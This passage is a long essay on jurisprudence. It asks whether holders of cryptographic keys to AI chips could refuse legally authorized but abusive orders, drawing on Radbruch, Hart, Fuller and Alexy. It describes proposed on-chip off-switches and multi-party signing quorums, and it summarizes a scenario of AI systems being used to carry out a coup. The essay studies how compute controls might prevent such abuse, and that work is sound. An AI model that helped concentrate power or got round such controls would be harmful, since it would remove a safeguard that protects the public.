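# The Radbruch Formula and the Hart–Fuller Debate as Grounds for Refusing Lawful Orders

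## What is a lawful order, and who might hold the keys to AI computing power?

The Radbruch formula is a test for deciding when a statute is too unjust to count as law. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch published it in 1946, after German judges had spent twelve years applying Nazi legislation. In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against it, holding that a wicked statute can be law and may still be too evil to obey. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered him the same year, and lawyers now call the exchange the Hart–Fuller debate. The debate is about the concept of law, but it matters in practice to soldiers, judges and civil servants, who sometimes receive monstrous orders that are backed by statute and need to know on what ground, if any, they may refuse. Some recent proposals for controlling artificial intelligence would add to that list a person or institution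 that must consent before a large number of AI chips will run.

### Validity, duty and punishment

Suppose a parliament passes a statute that requires telephone companies to list everyone who has called the offices of an opposition party, and a ministry orders an engineer at one company to run the search. Is the statute valid law? Morally, should the engineer comply? What will happen to an engineer who refuses? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people blur them in ordinary talk ("it's the law, so you have to").

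A rule is legally valid when it has the status of law in a given legal system. It normally gets that status through a chain of legal authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of a by-law that a corporation made, under powers that a legislature conferred, in a manner that a constitution provides. Similarly, an order is lawful when the person who gives it acts within a power that such a chain supports. Checking the chain takes research, sometimes a lot of it, but need not involve moral judgment. A historian can know that Athenian law included ostracism without knowing whether ostracism was justified.

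Legal positivism is the view that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as enactment, judicial decision and the customs of officials, and not on its moral merit. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Positivists can therefore accept that a rule is law and still deny that people must obey it. Critics sometimes accuse them of requiring obedience to whatever the legislature enacts, an accusation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls baseless. Austin and Jeremy Bentham thought that whether to obey depends on the consequences, and that disobedience is sometimes fully justified. Hart allowed a limited duty to obey, based on fairness, that does not cover unfair or pointless laws. Joseph Raz, a later positivist, denied that there is even a provisional duty to obey the law, including the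 law of a just state.

Natural law theory is the family of views on which law has a necessary connection with morality. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law*, the authority of legal standards derives at least partly from their moral merit. The tradition's slogan is "an unjust law is not a law." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* compares this to "an invalid argument is no argument," which means that an argument fails to do what arguments are for, not that nobody made one. On this reading, an unjust statute is law by the ordinary tests but lacks the decisive claim on conduct that law purports to have. If the slogan means only this, it comes very close to Hart's own position. Some defenders of the tradition also hold that judges should deny the legal character of a gravely unjust statute, and there the disagreement with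 positivism has consequences in court.

Punishment is a separate matter from duty. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a legal duty is essentially an instruction to officials to impose a sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* sets out Hart's objection that some duties carry no sanction. A country's highest court, for example, has a duty to apply the law, but nobody is in place to punish it if it doesn't. A state can also punish people for breaking rules that they had no moral duty to follow. So the engineer may be right that the surveillance statute deserves no obedience, or even that it is not law, and still go to prison, because that depends on what the police and the courts believe.

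### An order to commit a crime, and an order under a statute

Suppose an officer orders a prison guard to beat a prisoner in a country whose statutes forbid it. The officer has no legal power to give this order, and positivists and natural lawyers will agree that the guard may lawfully refuse. Refusing is hard in practice because it takes courage, and sometimes because the guard doesn't know the statutes.

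If the legislature amends the prison act so that officers may order beatings, the chain of authority is intact and the guard can no longer cite the act against the order. If the constitution still forbids cruelty, the amendment fails by the legal system's own criteria and the order is unlawful. But the government may also have amended the constitution or packed the court that interprets it, and then the guard cannot rely on the constitution either. The guard then faces a legalized order, which serves an abuse or seizure of power but has a duly enacted statute, decree or court ruling behind it. Natural law writers have long recognized this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the use of law to mask fundamentally lawless decisions among the characteristic forms of tyranny, and political scientists now speak of autocratic legalism when a government dismantles constitutional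 limits by formally lawful steps.

A person who receives such an order can still appeal to law from outside the state. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading German war criminals from 1945, rejected the argument that compliance with German law could make their acts lawful. It relied on international law and, for crimes against humanity, on what it called the "elementary dictates of humanity." But that judgment came after Germany had lost the war, and an official who refused an order in 1942 had no such tribunal to turn to. Inside the system, a person can only say that the statute is not law, or accept that it is law and disobey it.

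### Locks on computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes hardware the easiest part of AI to govern. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips, owners can shut users out, and regulators can measure how much computation takes place. Access to chips is therefore an obvious point at which someone could refuse to allow a use of AI.

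One idea that Sastry and colleagues survey is multi-party control, in which several keyholders must agree before computing power is unlocked. They picture a "start switch" for the riskiest uses, both training new models and running finished ones, with control divided through digital votes and vetoes. Manufacturers would modify the chips to use a multisignature protocol, a cryptographic method that would let a job start only once every party had signed it with its own secret key. The keyholders might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

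Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. They describe a system in which several authorized people must act together to unlock a weapon, which guards against error and malice and makes it easier to hold people to account. The comparison fits the cryptography better than it fits the problem of refusal. A nuclear lock exists to stop a use that the chain of command has not authorized. When the order is genuine, the people with the codes are expected to enter them, so the nuclear case would offer little guidance to a keyholder who also had to judge the order.

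The same paper warns that multi-party control could spread power out, because no one could start a dangerous project alone, but could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. A keyholder who can stop a coup can also stop medical research, or demand something in return for allowing it, and the paper notes that schemes with many vetoes have blocked progress toward their designers' own goals. Keyholders also have to know enough about a computing job to judge it, while its owner may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest narrow disclosure and perhaps zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes up the multisignature proposal and adds checks on those who govern: tamper-evident logs of every license, rules that lapse without renewal,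 and standing for civil society groups to challenge decisions before independent review bodies.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip that works only with signed permission. Thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks," are scattered across the chip, and each controls an operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a long random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer, who uses a private key to sign a license for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is genuine, adds to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. Nobody can reuse an old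 license, because the next random number will be different. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

In this design, a thief with the only signing key could license any chip forever, so Petrie recommends a quorum of several independent parties who must cooperate to use the keys. The paper doesn't specify who they should be, though it mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) discuss the politics in more detail in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules, which could require several states to approve a large training run.

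With Petrie's off-switch, the chip stops by default, so a keyholder can refuse simply by not signing, without sabotaging anything. But the license covers an amount of computation, whatever its purpose, and a keyholder could not tell from the license request what the chips were about to do. In the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, the parties sign a particular job. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, in case an attacker destroys the originals. This is sound engineering, but whoever can command the backups may be able to sign in a refuser's place.

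Each keyholder's power to block a job depends on how many keyholders must sign. If *n* parties hold keys and *k* of them must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a job. With seven keyholders, one refusal is enough if all must sign, but it takes three if any five signatures will do. As an invented example of how extra keyholders help, suppose that each of five has a 20 percent chance of refusing some abuse, and that each decides independently. If all five must sign, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, against 20 percent with a single keyholder. Extra keyholders also block more harmless jobs. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a harmless job, five of them will block about 23 percent of harmless jobs.

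### What exists in 2026

Multi-party control of AI chips exists only in papers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and puts this one in the lowest category, noting that "No prototype exists." Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what should happen when one of them fails to respond. The last question matters to anyone who might refuse an order, because withholding a signature is not a veto if the system treats silence as consent after a deadline. Off-switches in the chip rank one step higher, as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

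Existing controls are cruder. Companies that rent out computing power can suspend a customer's account or cut its supply of chips, a practice Ansari classes as already in wide use. In that sense, a cloud company is a keyholder today, usually the only one for its own machines. Its refusal has limited effect because customers can move to another provider, and a government that owns its data centers doesn't need a cloud company's consent.

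Current American bills would not create a system of shared keys either. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers want to attach to the annual defense bill, would track exported chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals to catch smuggling to China. Tracking a chip would not give anyone a vote on its use. The main semiconductor trade group called such tracking untested, while Nvidia representatives reportedly told one of the bill's sponsors in private that they could do it. The measure was still pending in early December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) records. Another bill, the subject of Roll Call's *AI companies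 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would give the Department of Homeland Security statutory power to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, so the decision would rest with the state.

The main reason to require several keys is to prevent coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, starts from the point that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that did those jobs and obeyed one person would end that dependence. Forethought therefore proposes spreading decisions among more people again. Several senior officials might have to approve orders to military AI, possibly with a judicial veto, and contracts would let AI companies and governments veto especially dangerous projects. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon was over contract terms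 of this general kind. Legalized orders are hard for any such scheme to stop, because legality is the first thing a keyholder is likely to check. Forethought's first rule for AI systems is that they should follow the law, yet it concedes that some steps toward a coup "aren't technically illegal." In one of its scenarios, a president replaces government staff with loyal AI systems, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. Keyholders in that position no longer decide independently, because each asks a lawyer and the lawyers all read the same statute and ruling. The 67 percent in the earlier example then drops back toward 20 percent, or below it.

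## What does Radbruch's formula say, and who may apply it?

A lawyer who finds a duly enacted statute behind an order will normally advise a keyholder to comply. Radbruch thought that in extreme cases one must also ask whether the statute is law at all. He was a Social Democrat who had served as justice minister in the 1920s and lost his university chair when the Nazis came to power. The formula comes from his short essay *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law (1946)*, which Bonnie Litschewski Paulson and Stanley Paulson translated into English in 2006. Writers usually quote two or three sentences of it. Much of the rest discusses criminal cases of the time and tightly limits who may use the formula.

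### Two maxims and four cases

Radbruch writes that the Nazis bound soldiers with the maxim "an order is an order" and jurists with the maxim "a law is a law." The soldiers' maxim always had limits, because the German military code did not oblige soldiers to obey orders that served criminal purposes. Jurists recognized no such exception for statutes, so a government could, at least in principle, remove the soldiers' exception by passing a statute that made the ordered act legal.

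After the war, German courts had to decide whether such statutes had ever been valid. In November 1945 a court in Wiesbaden held that the statutes confiscating Jewish property conflicted with natural law and had been void from the moment they were enacted. Radbruch then describes four criminal cases from the Soviet zone.

The best-known case in the essay concerns a justice department clerk named Puttfarken, who had informed on a merchant named Göttig for writing on a toilet wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death for preparing high treason, and the state executed him. In 1946 a Thuringian court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment. Puttfarken had not killed anyone himself, so the prosecutor offered three legal grounds for convicting him. The first was that Puttfarken was an indirect perpetrator, who had used the court as his weapon.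 The second was that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers and Puttfarken was their accomplice. As a last resort, the prosecutor cited an Allied law on crimes against humanity, which applied whether or not an act had broken domestic law. The court chose the accomplice theory, which implied that the judges had committed murder. The prosecutor also pointed out that no statute, even under Hitler, had obliged Puttfarken to inform on anyone, so the case is not about a person who obeyed an order.

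In Saxony, the chief prosecutor announced that he would hold judges criminally responsible for inhuman death sentences, even those based on Nazi statutes. In Halle, a court condemned two executioner's assistants, Kleine and Rose, to death. Kleine had taken part in 931 executions in less than a year and earned 26,433 marks, about 28 marks for each. The reported justification was that an assistant could stop at any time, for health reasons or otherwise. Only in the last of the four cases did anyone refuse anything. A soldier deserted in 1943, disgusted by the treatment of the prisoners of war he was guarding, and when a sergeant came to arrest him, he shot the sergeant in the back. The Saxon prosecutor dropped the case in 1946 on grounds of necessity.

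### Why an unjust statute is usually law

Radbruch argues that the power behind a statute can explain why people are forced to comply with it, but never why they ought to. He is rejecting the view, which he attributes to positivists, that a statute is valid if it had enough power behind it. He holds that a statute needs some value to create an obligation, and he names three values that law should serve.

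Legal certainty is the value of having settled rules that people can rely on. Radbruch thinks any statute is better than none because every statute, whatever its content, provides some certainty. Purposiveness is the law's usefulness to the public. Justice, at its core, is the equal treatment of equals.

Radbruch ranks purposiveness last. The Nazis had taught that whatever benefits the people is law. Radbruch replied that, in the long run, only law that creates certainty and strives for justice benefits the people. On this ranking, a government that defends an order by citing the national interest relies on the weakest of the three values. Legal certainty ranks second because justice itself requires it. It is unjust to apply a rule differently from one town to the next, or to change it tomorrow for people who relied on it today. So when a duly enacted statute is unjust, there are considerations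 of justice both for and against applying it, and Radbruch calls this a conflict of justice with itself.

### The two clauses

The intolerability clause settles most such conflicts in favor of the statute. Enacted law prevails even when it is unjust and does the public no good, unless its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that the statute, as "flawed law," must yield. An unfair or foolish tax is therefore still law. Radbruch says the line cannot be drawn more sharply than this.

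The disavowal clause concerns what lawmakers were trying to do. Where they made no attempt at justice and deliberately betrayed equality, the statute is worse than flawed law and "lacks completely the very nature of law." Radbruch thought this line could be drawn with the utmost clarity. Injustice comes in degrees, so people will dispute any cutoff, but whether lawmakers attempted justice is a yes-or-no question. The clause depends on his definition of law as an institution whose whole meaning is to serve justice. *Radbruch's Legal Philosophy* (Vinx, 2025) quotes a 1924 article in which Radbruch had already made the same point by comparing law with science. Science is whatever people undertake in the service of truth, successfully or not, so a chemist whose experiment fails has still done science, while one who invents the data has not.

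In the Nazi case the yes-or-no question was easy, because leading Nazis had answered it in print. In 1932 a court condemned five storm troopers to death for murdering a Communist in the village of Potempa. Hitler sent the murderers a telegram of sympathy, and the party ideologue Alfred Rosenberg wrote that neither people nor murders are all alike, so a patriotic killer deserved different treatment. Radbruch took this as evidence that the Nazis had meant from the beginning to abandon equal treatment. Few governments are so open about their motives. A cabinet that wants to cripple the opposition can write a preamble about public safety, and anyone who invokes the disavowal clause then has to prove that the preamble is a lie. The intolerability clause requires no proof of motive, only a conflict between the statute and justice that is too severe to tolerate, but it doesn't set a precise threshold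 for that.

Scholars disagree about whether the two clauses have the same effect. Seidel (2026) argues in *Radbruch Revisited* that an intolerably unjust statute remains formally law, though courts must not apply it, whereas a statute whose makers deliberately betrayed equality was never law and can have no legal consequences. Vinx treats both clauses as grounds of invalidity. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to refuse an order, but it could matter at a later trial. A defendant broke no law if the statute was never law, but if it was flawed law, the defendant needs a court to agree that the flaw was intolerable.

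### One party and the whole state

Radbruch gives three examples of statutory lawlessness. Some statutes treated human beings as subhuman and denied them human rights. Others threatened the same punishment, often death, for the slightest and the most serious offenses, because the regime wanted to intimidate people. He also includes the enactments by which the Nazi Party "claimed for itself the whole of the state." These presumably include the law of July 1933 that made the Nazis the only legal party.

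The one-party enactments matter most for the control of AI computing power, because they concern the concentration of power itself and not the cruelties that followed. Radbruch's only explanation is that every party represents only a part of the state. It isn't obvious how a one-party statute betrays equality, since it need not put anyone in a lower legal class. Vinx's account of Radbruch's earlier philosophy suggests an answer. Radbruch believed that nobody can prove which of several reasonable views of a good society is correct, so someone has to decide, and the losers should obey because everyone has an interest in settling the matter. But this argument asks people to accept a decision among rival views that all have a right to compete. A party that abolishes its rivals no longer recognizes that right, so it is hard to see why they should still owe it obedience on this ground.

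In the earlier example, a statute makes telephone companies list everyone who has called an opposition party. In the 1924 article, Radbruch refused to call a decree law if it was directed against particular persons or groups and showed no will to treat equals equally. If the surveillance statute names the party, the engineer has a decent argument under the disavowal clause. If it covers "organizations under investigation for extremism," and a minister decides which ones those are, the argument is much weaker, although the same people end up on the list. Even in the clear case, Radbruch conceded in 1924 that such a decree might be valid and binding in an emergency, and he gave up that concession only after the war.

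### The limits that Radbruch set

Directly after his examples, Radbruch warned of the "frightful dangers for legal certainty" in denying that duly enacted statutes are law. He hoped that the twelve years of Nazi rule would remain a unique aberration, and he wanted to do justice to their victims while sacrificing as little legal certainty as possible. He therefore opposed letting every judge invalidate statutes on his own initiative and wanted to reserve that power for a higher court or the legislature.

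The American zone already had legislation of this kind. One act, passed by a new government after the old one fell, provided that political resistance to National Socialism was not punishable. Radbruch thought that this act covered cases like that of the deserter, the one man in his essay who had refused, and he relied on it there rather than on the formula.

Radbruch was also cautious about punishing the people who had complied. In his view, Puttfarken was guilty of murder as an indirect perpetrator if he had wanted Göttig dead and used the court to kill him. If Puttfarken had supplied evidence and left the decision to the court, he was guilty only if the judges were. But under German law a judge could be guilty of homicide only if he had also perverted the law. Radbruch doubted that judges who had learned to recognize only enacted law could have intended to pervert it (his separate claim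 that positivism had disarmed them is disputed). A judge who did intend it could still plead necessity, since calling a Nazi statute lawless might have gotten him killed. Radbruch called this a painful defense, because a judge ought to hold to justice even at the risk of his life.

Radbruch found the executioners' case the simplest. The relevant offense was deliberately carrying out a punishment that should not be carried out. He followed the criminal lawyer Karl Binding, who held that an executioner has the same relation to the sentence as a judge has to the statute, and that his whole duty is to carry it out exactly. On this view, the executioner doesn't have to verify that the sentence is legal, and a court can't blame him for failing to resign, although the Halle court had apparently stressed that the assistants were free to stop.

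### Alexy's defense

Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at Kiel, has done more than anyone to turn the formula into a general theory of law. *Inclusive Non-Positivism* (Alexy, 2015) shortens it to "extreme injustice is not law," which reduces Radbruch's two clauses to one threshold. Below that threshold, an unjust statute is defective but valid. Alexy contrasts this position with the view he finds in Augustine, that any injustice destroys validity, and the view he attributes to Kant, that injustice makes law defective but never invalid.

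Alexy's argument starts from the idea that law necessarily involves a claim to correctness. A constitution whose first article declared the country a sovereign, federal and unjust republic would seem absurd. Alexy explains the absurdity as a contradiction between what the article declares and what anyone who frames a constitution implicitly claims. The same contradiction arises when a judge imposes a life sentence and adds that this is a wrong interpretation of the law. In hard cases, statutes and precedents don't settle the outcome, so a judge who still claims to decide correctly must rely on other standards. Since these cases are about who should get what, those standards will be moral ones.

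This shows at most that law makes a moral claim. As Vinx notes, the positivist Joseph Raz accepted that law claims moral authority but denied that it always has any. Alexy needs another step to get from the claim to a limit on validity. He says that law contains a principle of legal certainty and a principle of justice, and that when they conflict we have to balance them by asking how badly each would suffer. He takes an example from Hans Kelsen, who wrote that the law of totalitarian states empowers governments to put people in concentration camps for their religion or race, and even to kill them. Treating such a rule as valid would damage justice as severely as anything could, while treating it as invalid would reduce certainty only a little, because even in a totalitarian state many rules are not extremely unjust and would remain in force. Justice therefore outweighs certainty here, although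 it would not for an ordinary bad statute.

Raz and others object that one can't find out what a thing is by arguing about what would be good. Alexy replies that this depends on whether the person asking is an observer or a participant. An observer wants to know how officials actually decide cases, which positivism describes well. A participant, such as a judge, wants to know the correct legal answer, and moral reasons count toward that answer. A keyholder who has to respond to an order is a participant, but also has an observer's interest in what the courts will do to someone who refuses.

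Another objection is that people disagree about morality. Kelsen thought that theories like Alexy's presuppose an absolute morality, valid everywhere and at all times, and that no such morality exists. Alexy answers that the formula needs only some cases in which a single answer is possible, not a complete morality, and he offers slavery and the abolition of religious freedom as examples. Reasonable people can disagree about many other questions, and we need enacted law to settle those because argument cannot. He is arguing, in effect, that people recognize an injustice more surely the more extreme it is, so a test limited to extreme cases applies where moral judgment is most reliable.

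This is a good reply to someone who doubts that anyone can know that a law is evil. It helps less with vagueness, because some cases will still fall near the threshold. *O que significa "a injustiça extrema não é direito"?* (2015), a critique of Alexy, argues that a scale with three grades of injustice is too coarse to identify extreme injustice, and proposes dividing each grade again. Finer grades may help a court explain its decisions, but someone still has to assign each case to a grade. Seidel complains that Radbruch gave no objective criteria for what is intolerable and did not say who decides.

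Extreme injustice is harder to recognize in a concentration of power than in an atrocity. Kelsen's camps are an easy case, but a statute that postpones an election by a year, or gives the president sole command of a military AI system, may look defensible on the day a keyholder has to respond, even if it later proves to have been the decisive step. Alexy relies on extreme injustice being easier to recognize, but that recognition may come only after the new ruler no longer needs anyone's consent. His claim that invalidation reduces legal certainty only slightly also fits a high court better than a group of keyholders. The rest of the law stays predictable when one court strikes down one monstrous rule, but if every company or official with a key can do the same, nobody can be sure which statutes will take effect.

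### Who was supposed to use the formula?

Vinx thinks it is a legend that the essay was the work of a positivist whom Nazism had converted, as Hart described it. By his account, Radbruch argued as early as 1914 that legal duties are a kind of moral duty, and that a citizen may in extreme cases deny the validity of an unjust statute. In a later edition of the same textbook, Radbruch wrote of "shameful laws" that conscience rightly refuses to obey, such as the law that had outlawed the Social Democratic Party in imperial Germany. But he held that judges, who had sworn to apply the statute, must never ask whether it was just, because otherwise the law could not settle disputes between people with different values. After 1945, according to Vinx, Radbruch extended to officials this question that he had previously left to citizens. Vinx suggests that Radbruch's leniency toward the Nazi judges was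 a kind of mea culpa, since they had done what he told judges to do in his own textbook.

Part of the argument over Radbruch's conversion is about the meaning of "positivism". Raz remarks in *The argument from justice, or how not to reply to legal positivism* that the positivism Radbruch recanted was not what philosophers in Britain mean by the term. But there is also a substantive disagreement about whether the formula follows from Radbruch's earlier philosophy. Seidel denies that it does, because Radbruch's idea of justice contained only the formal rule of treating equals equally, which doesn't determine who is equal to whom. Vinx seems right about the disavowal clause, which the 1924 article comes close to stating. Seidel's objection is more troubling for the intolerability clause, since it is hard to measure how unjust a statute is without some view of what people are owed.

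Mertens (2002), in *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer*, thinks readers have mistaken the subject of Radbruch's essay. On this reading, Radbruch was mainly concerned with the legal position of judges who apply criminal statutes, which Hart failed to address. The essay would then be more about criminal liability than legal validity. Its structure supports this, since the formula takes up one paragraph, while Radbruch discusses who may be punished for what throughout the four cases and again at length near the end. Bix (2011), in *Radbruch's Formula and Conceptual Analysis*, proposes reading the formula as a prescription for judges, which a positivist could accept. Júlio Aguiar de Oliveira argues almost the opposite, that the formula belongs to the concept of law but does not tell judges how to decide.

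If Bix is right, a keyholder that is not a court can't simply apply the formula, because it is advice to courts. On Vinx's account, private citizens were entitled to ask Radbruch's question before judges were, and a company that holds a key might claim the same right. A regulator that holds a key could not claim it as easily, because a regulator is an official.

### Is a keyholder a judge or an executioner?

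The comparison with the executioner is a fairly good one. A keyholder also carries out a decision made by other people, through a technical act without which nothing happens. In Petrie's off-switch design, the license request doesn't indicate what the chips will compute, so its signer knows less than an executioner, who at least knows what a death sentence involves. If Radbruch would not trust every judge with the power to invalidate statutes, he would hardly have given it to engineers and compliance officers.

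On the other hand, an executioner can rely on the sentence because a court has, at least supposedly, examined the case. A keyholder who receives a decree may be the first person outside the government to look at it. If keyholders had to sign whatever was duly enacted, multi-party control would stop only unauthorized orders, as a nuclear lock does. Someone with a vote or veto over a particular use of computing power does work closer to a judge's than an executioner's.

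The comparison with the executioner also does not show that a keyholder must sign. Radbruch concluded that a court may not punish an executioner for complying, but it does not follow that an executioner must comply. If the reported justification from Halle was accurate, the assistants could have stopped whenever they liked. A keyholder who resembles an executioner would therefore be safe from blame for signing, and might still be free to decline. More would be expected of a keyholder who resembles a judge, because Radbruch thought that a judge ought to be willing to die for justice.

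Much depends on the job the keyholder has agreed to do. A keyholder who only checks that an order is authentic is close to the executioner. One whose charter calls for a judgment about the use itself is closer to a lower-court judge, and Radbruch did not want such judges to strike down statutes alone. Withholding the signature and referring the question to a higher court would be most faithful to his essay. Germany later adopted a similar rule for its ordinary judges, who must suspend a case and consult the Constitutional Court if they think a statute they have to apply is unconstitutional.

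Referring the question to a higher court would make the answer uniform, which is good for legal certainty but removes the independence that makes extra keyholders worth having. Five people who each ask whether an injustice is tolerable may well give five different answers, which helps if the aim is for at least one of them to stop a coup. Radbruch wanted to avoid this sort of uncertainty when he reserved the decision to a higher court. His solution works if that court is honest, but he left no procedure for a time when the highest court has already approved the order. He wrote after the Nazi regime had fallen, when Germans could hope to rebuild their courts.

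## What did Hart and Fuller disagree about?

Radbruch assumed that a jurist who faces a monstrous statute must ask whether it is law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, replied that this question matters much less than Radbruch supposed, because a statute can be law even if nobody should obey it. The paper began as a lecture at Harvard in April 1957. Fuller was in the audience, and Lacey (2008), in *Out of the ‘Witches’ Cauldron’*, reports that a witness remembered him pacing at the back of the room "like a hungry lion." Fuller demanded a right of reply, and his *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) appeared in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* as Hart's paper. Much of their argument about Radbruch concerns a single German judgment, which Hart misdescribed without Fuller correcting him.

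### The grudge informer

In October 1944 a German soldier on his way to a new posting spent a day at home with his wife. He told her what he thought of Hitler and the other Nazi leaders, and said it was too bad that Hitler had survived the assassination attempt of July 20. His wife had turned to other men during his years away and wanted to be rid of him. She repeated his remarks to the local party leader and added that a man who would say such a thing did not deserve to live. No law required her to report him. Yasaki (1962), in *On the discussion of fidelity to and validity of Nazi Laws*, adds that she testified under oath at his trial before a military tribunal. The tribunal sentenced him to death, but after a short time in prison he went back to the front.

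After the war, prosecutors charged both the wife and the judge who had sentenced her husband. They accused her of unlawful deprivation of liberty, an offense under the Criminal Code of 1871, which had stayed in force throughout the Nazi years. She answered that Nazi statutes had made her husband's remarks a crime, so she had only brought a criminal to justice. The trial court accepted this defense, but the court of appeal in Bamberg rejected it on July 27, 1949.

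The appeal judges treated the Nazi statutes as valid and convicted the wife anyway, though Hart wrote that they had declared the statute void because it offended "the sound conscience and sense of justice of all decent human beings." According to Yasaki, they called the statutes highly iniquitous and thought that most Germans had felt them to be terror laws. But they held that the statutes did not violate natural law, because they only ordered people to keep silent and did not order anyone to do what all civilized nations consider wrong. The sentencing judge had therefore been bound to apply them and was not guilty. The wife was guilty because she had a right to inform but no duty to, and had deliberately used the tribunal as her instrument. The words about decent human beings described what she had done, not the statute. The prosecutor had offered this theory of indirect perpetration against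 Puttfarken, and Radbruch favored it for any informer who wanted his victim dead.

In *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, Dyzenhaus (2008) reads the court as also implying that the result would have been different if a statute had commanded people to do something immoral and punished them for refusing. On this reading, a tribunal that imprisoned someone for refusing would itself have acted illegally. The soldier's case did not raise this point, so the court never had to say which commands would qualify.

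Yasaki traces the mistake mainly to an earlier report of the case in the *Harvard Law Review*. H. O. Pappe corrected it in the *Modern Law Review* in 1960. Hart accepted the correction in his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, and again in a footnote when he reprinted the lecture, but he thought readers could treat his version of the case as hypothetical. Oren Gross, a law professor at Minnesota, repeated the wrong version as late as 2021 in an essay.

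A philosophical argument can rest on a hypothetical case, and this one isn't far-fetched. The Wiesbaden court had declared the confiscation statutes void in 1945, though not to imprison anyone. The real Bamberg judgment also partly has the fault Hart complained of. The court held that the husband's sentence was lawful but that procuring it was a crime. Dyzenhaus finds this rather contrived, the work of judges determined to convict the informer without incriminating the tribunal. But Hart was wrong to present the case as a victory for natural law. Yasaki reports that German courts commonly avoided ruling on the validity of Nazi statutes, because many innocent acts had also rested on them.

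### Hart's case for admitting that it was law

Hart was defending the positivist distinction between law and its merit, which he took from Bentham and Austin. Bentham described two kinds of people who blur it. The anarchist reasons that a rule ought not to be law, so it isn't law and he may ignore it. The reactionary assumes that because a rule is law, it must be as it ought to be, and nobody should criticize it. Bentham's usual advice was "to obey punctually; to censure freely," but he knew that the law in any society might become so evil that people had to consider resisting it, and he wanted them to see clearly what they were deciding.

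Radbruch took such trouble to deny that evil statutes are law that he seemed to Hart to share the reactionary's assumption that people must obey whatever is law. Hart called this an "enormous overvaluation" of the bare fact that a rule is valid. When somebody defends an atrocity by saying that the law is the law, Hart thought the liberal answer was to agree and then point out that this doesn't settle whether to obey.

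Hart's charge of confusion is only partly fair. When Radbruch called a statute valid, he already meant that it had some claim to obedience, so he separated the question of validity from the question of obedience less sharply than Hart did. Some of what Hart treats as confusion is a different use of the word "valid," and Hart admits that one can't fully appreciate Radbruch's view without the nuances of the German word *Recht*, which carries a sense of what is right. But Hart also thought it mattered a good deal which words a court used, so the disagreement was about more than words.

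Hart asked what Germany could have done with the informer. It could have let her go, though he sympathized with the view that this would have been bad. It could have passed an openly retroactive statute that made her act a crime. Or its courts could have declared the old statute void and convicted her under the code of 1871, as he believed the Bamberg court had done. Hart preferred the retroactive statute because it would be candid about what was being sacrificed. Punishing people for something that was lawful when they did it breaks a principle that he called very precious, and a legislature that passes such a statute openly admits that it is choosing the lesser of two evils. A court that declares the old statute void reaches the same result while treating the case as an ordinary one. He thought this insincerity encourages people to believe that all their values will fit together in the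 end, and that they never have to give one up for another.

Hart's other reason was that moral protest is most powerful when it is simple, and Radbruch had complicated it. If we say with Bentham and Austin that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed," everyone can understand us. If we say that the evil thing is not law at all, many people won't believe it, and those willing to consider it will first have to work through a lot of philosophy.

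The argument about the informer concerns how a new government should treat people who went along with the old one. The argument about protest also helps someone who still lives under the old government and has received an order. Candor is riskier for this person than for a legislature, because someone who admits that the order is lawful has conceded half of the prosecutor's case. Hart's claim that the plain protest is more powerful is also a guess about how people respond, and he gave no evidence for it.

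### The wording of the Nazi statutes

Fuller objected that Hart had assumed there was Nazi law to be faithful or unfaithful to, without asking what "law" had meant under the Nazis. He translated the two statutes the wife's defense depended on.

The 1938 act set the death penalty for anyone who publicly incited others to refuse military service, or who otherwise publicly tried to destroy the will of the German people to hold out against their enemies. The husband had spoken in private, to a woman who could not serve in the army. But the courts of the time generally ignored the word "publicly."

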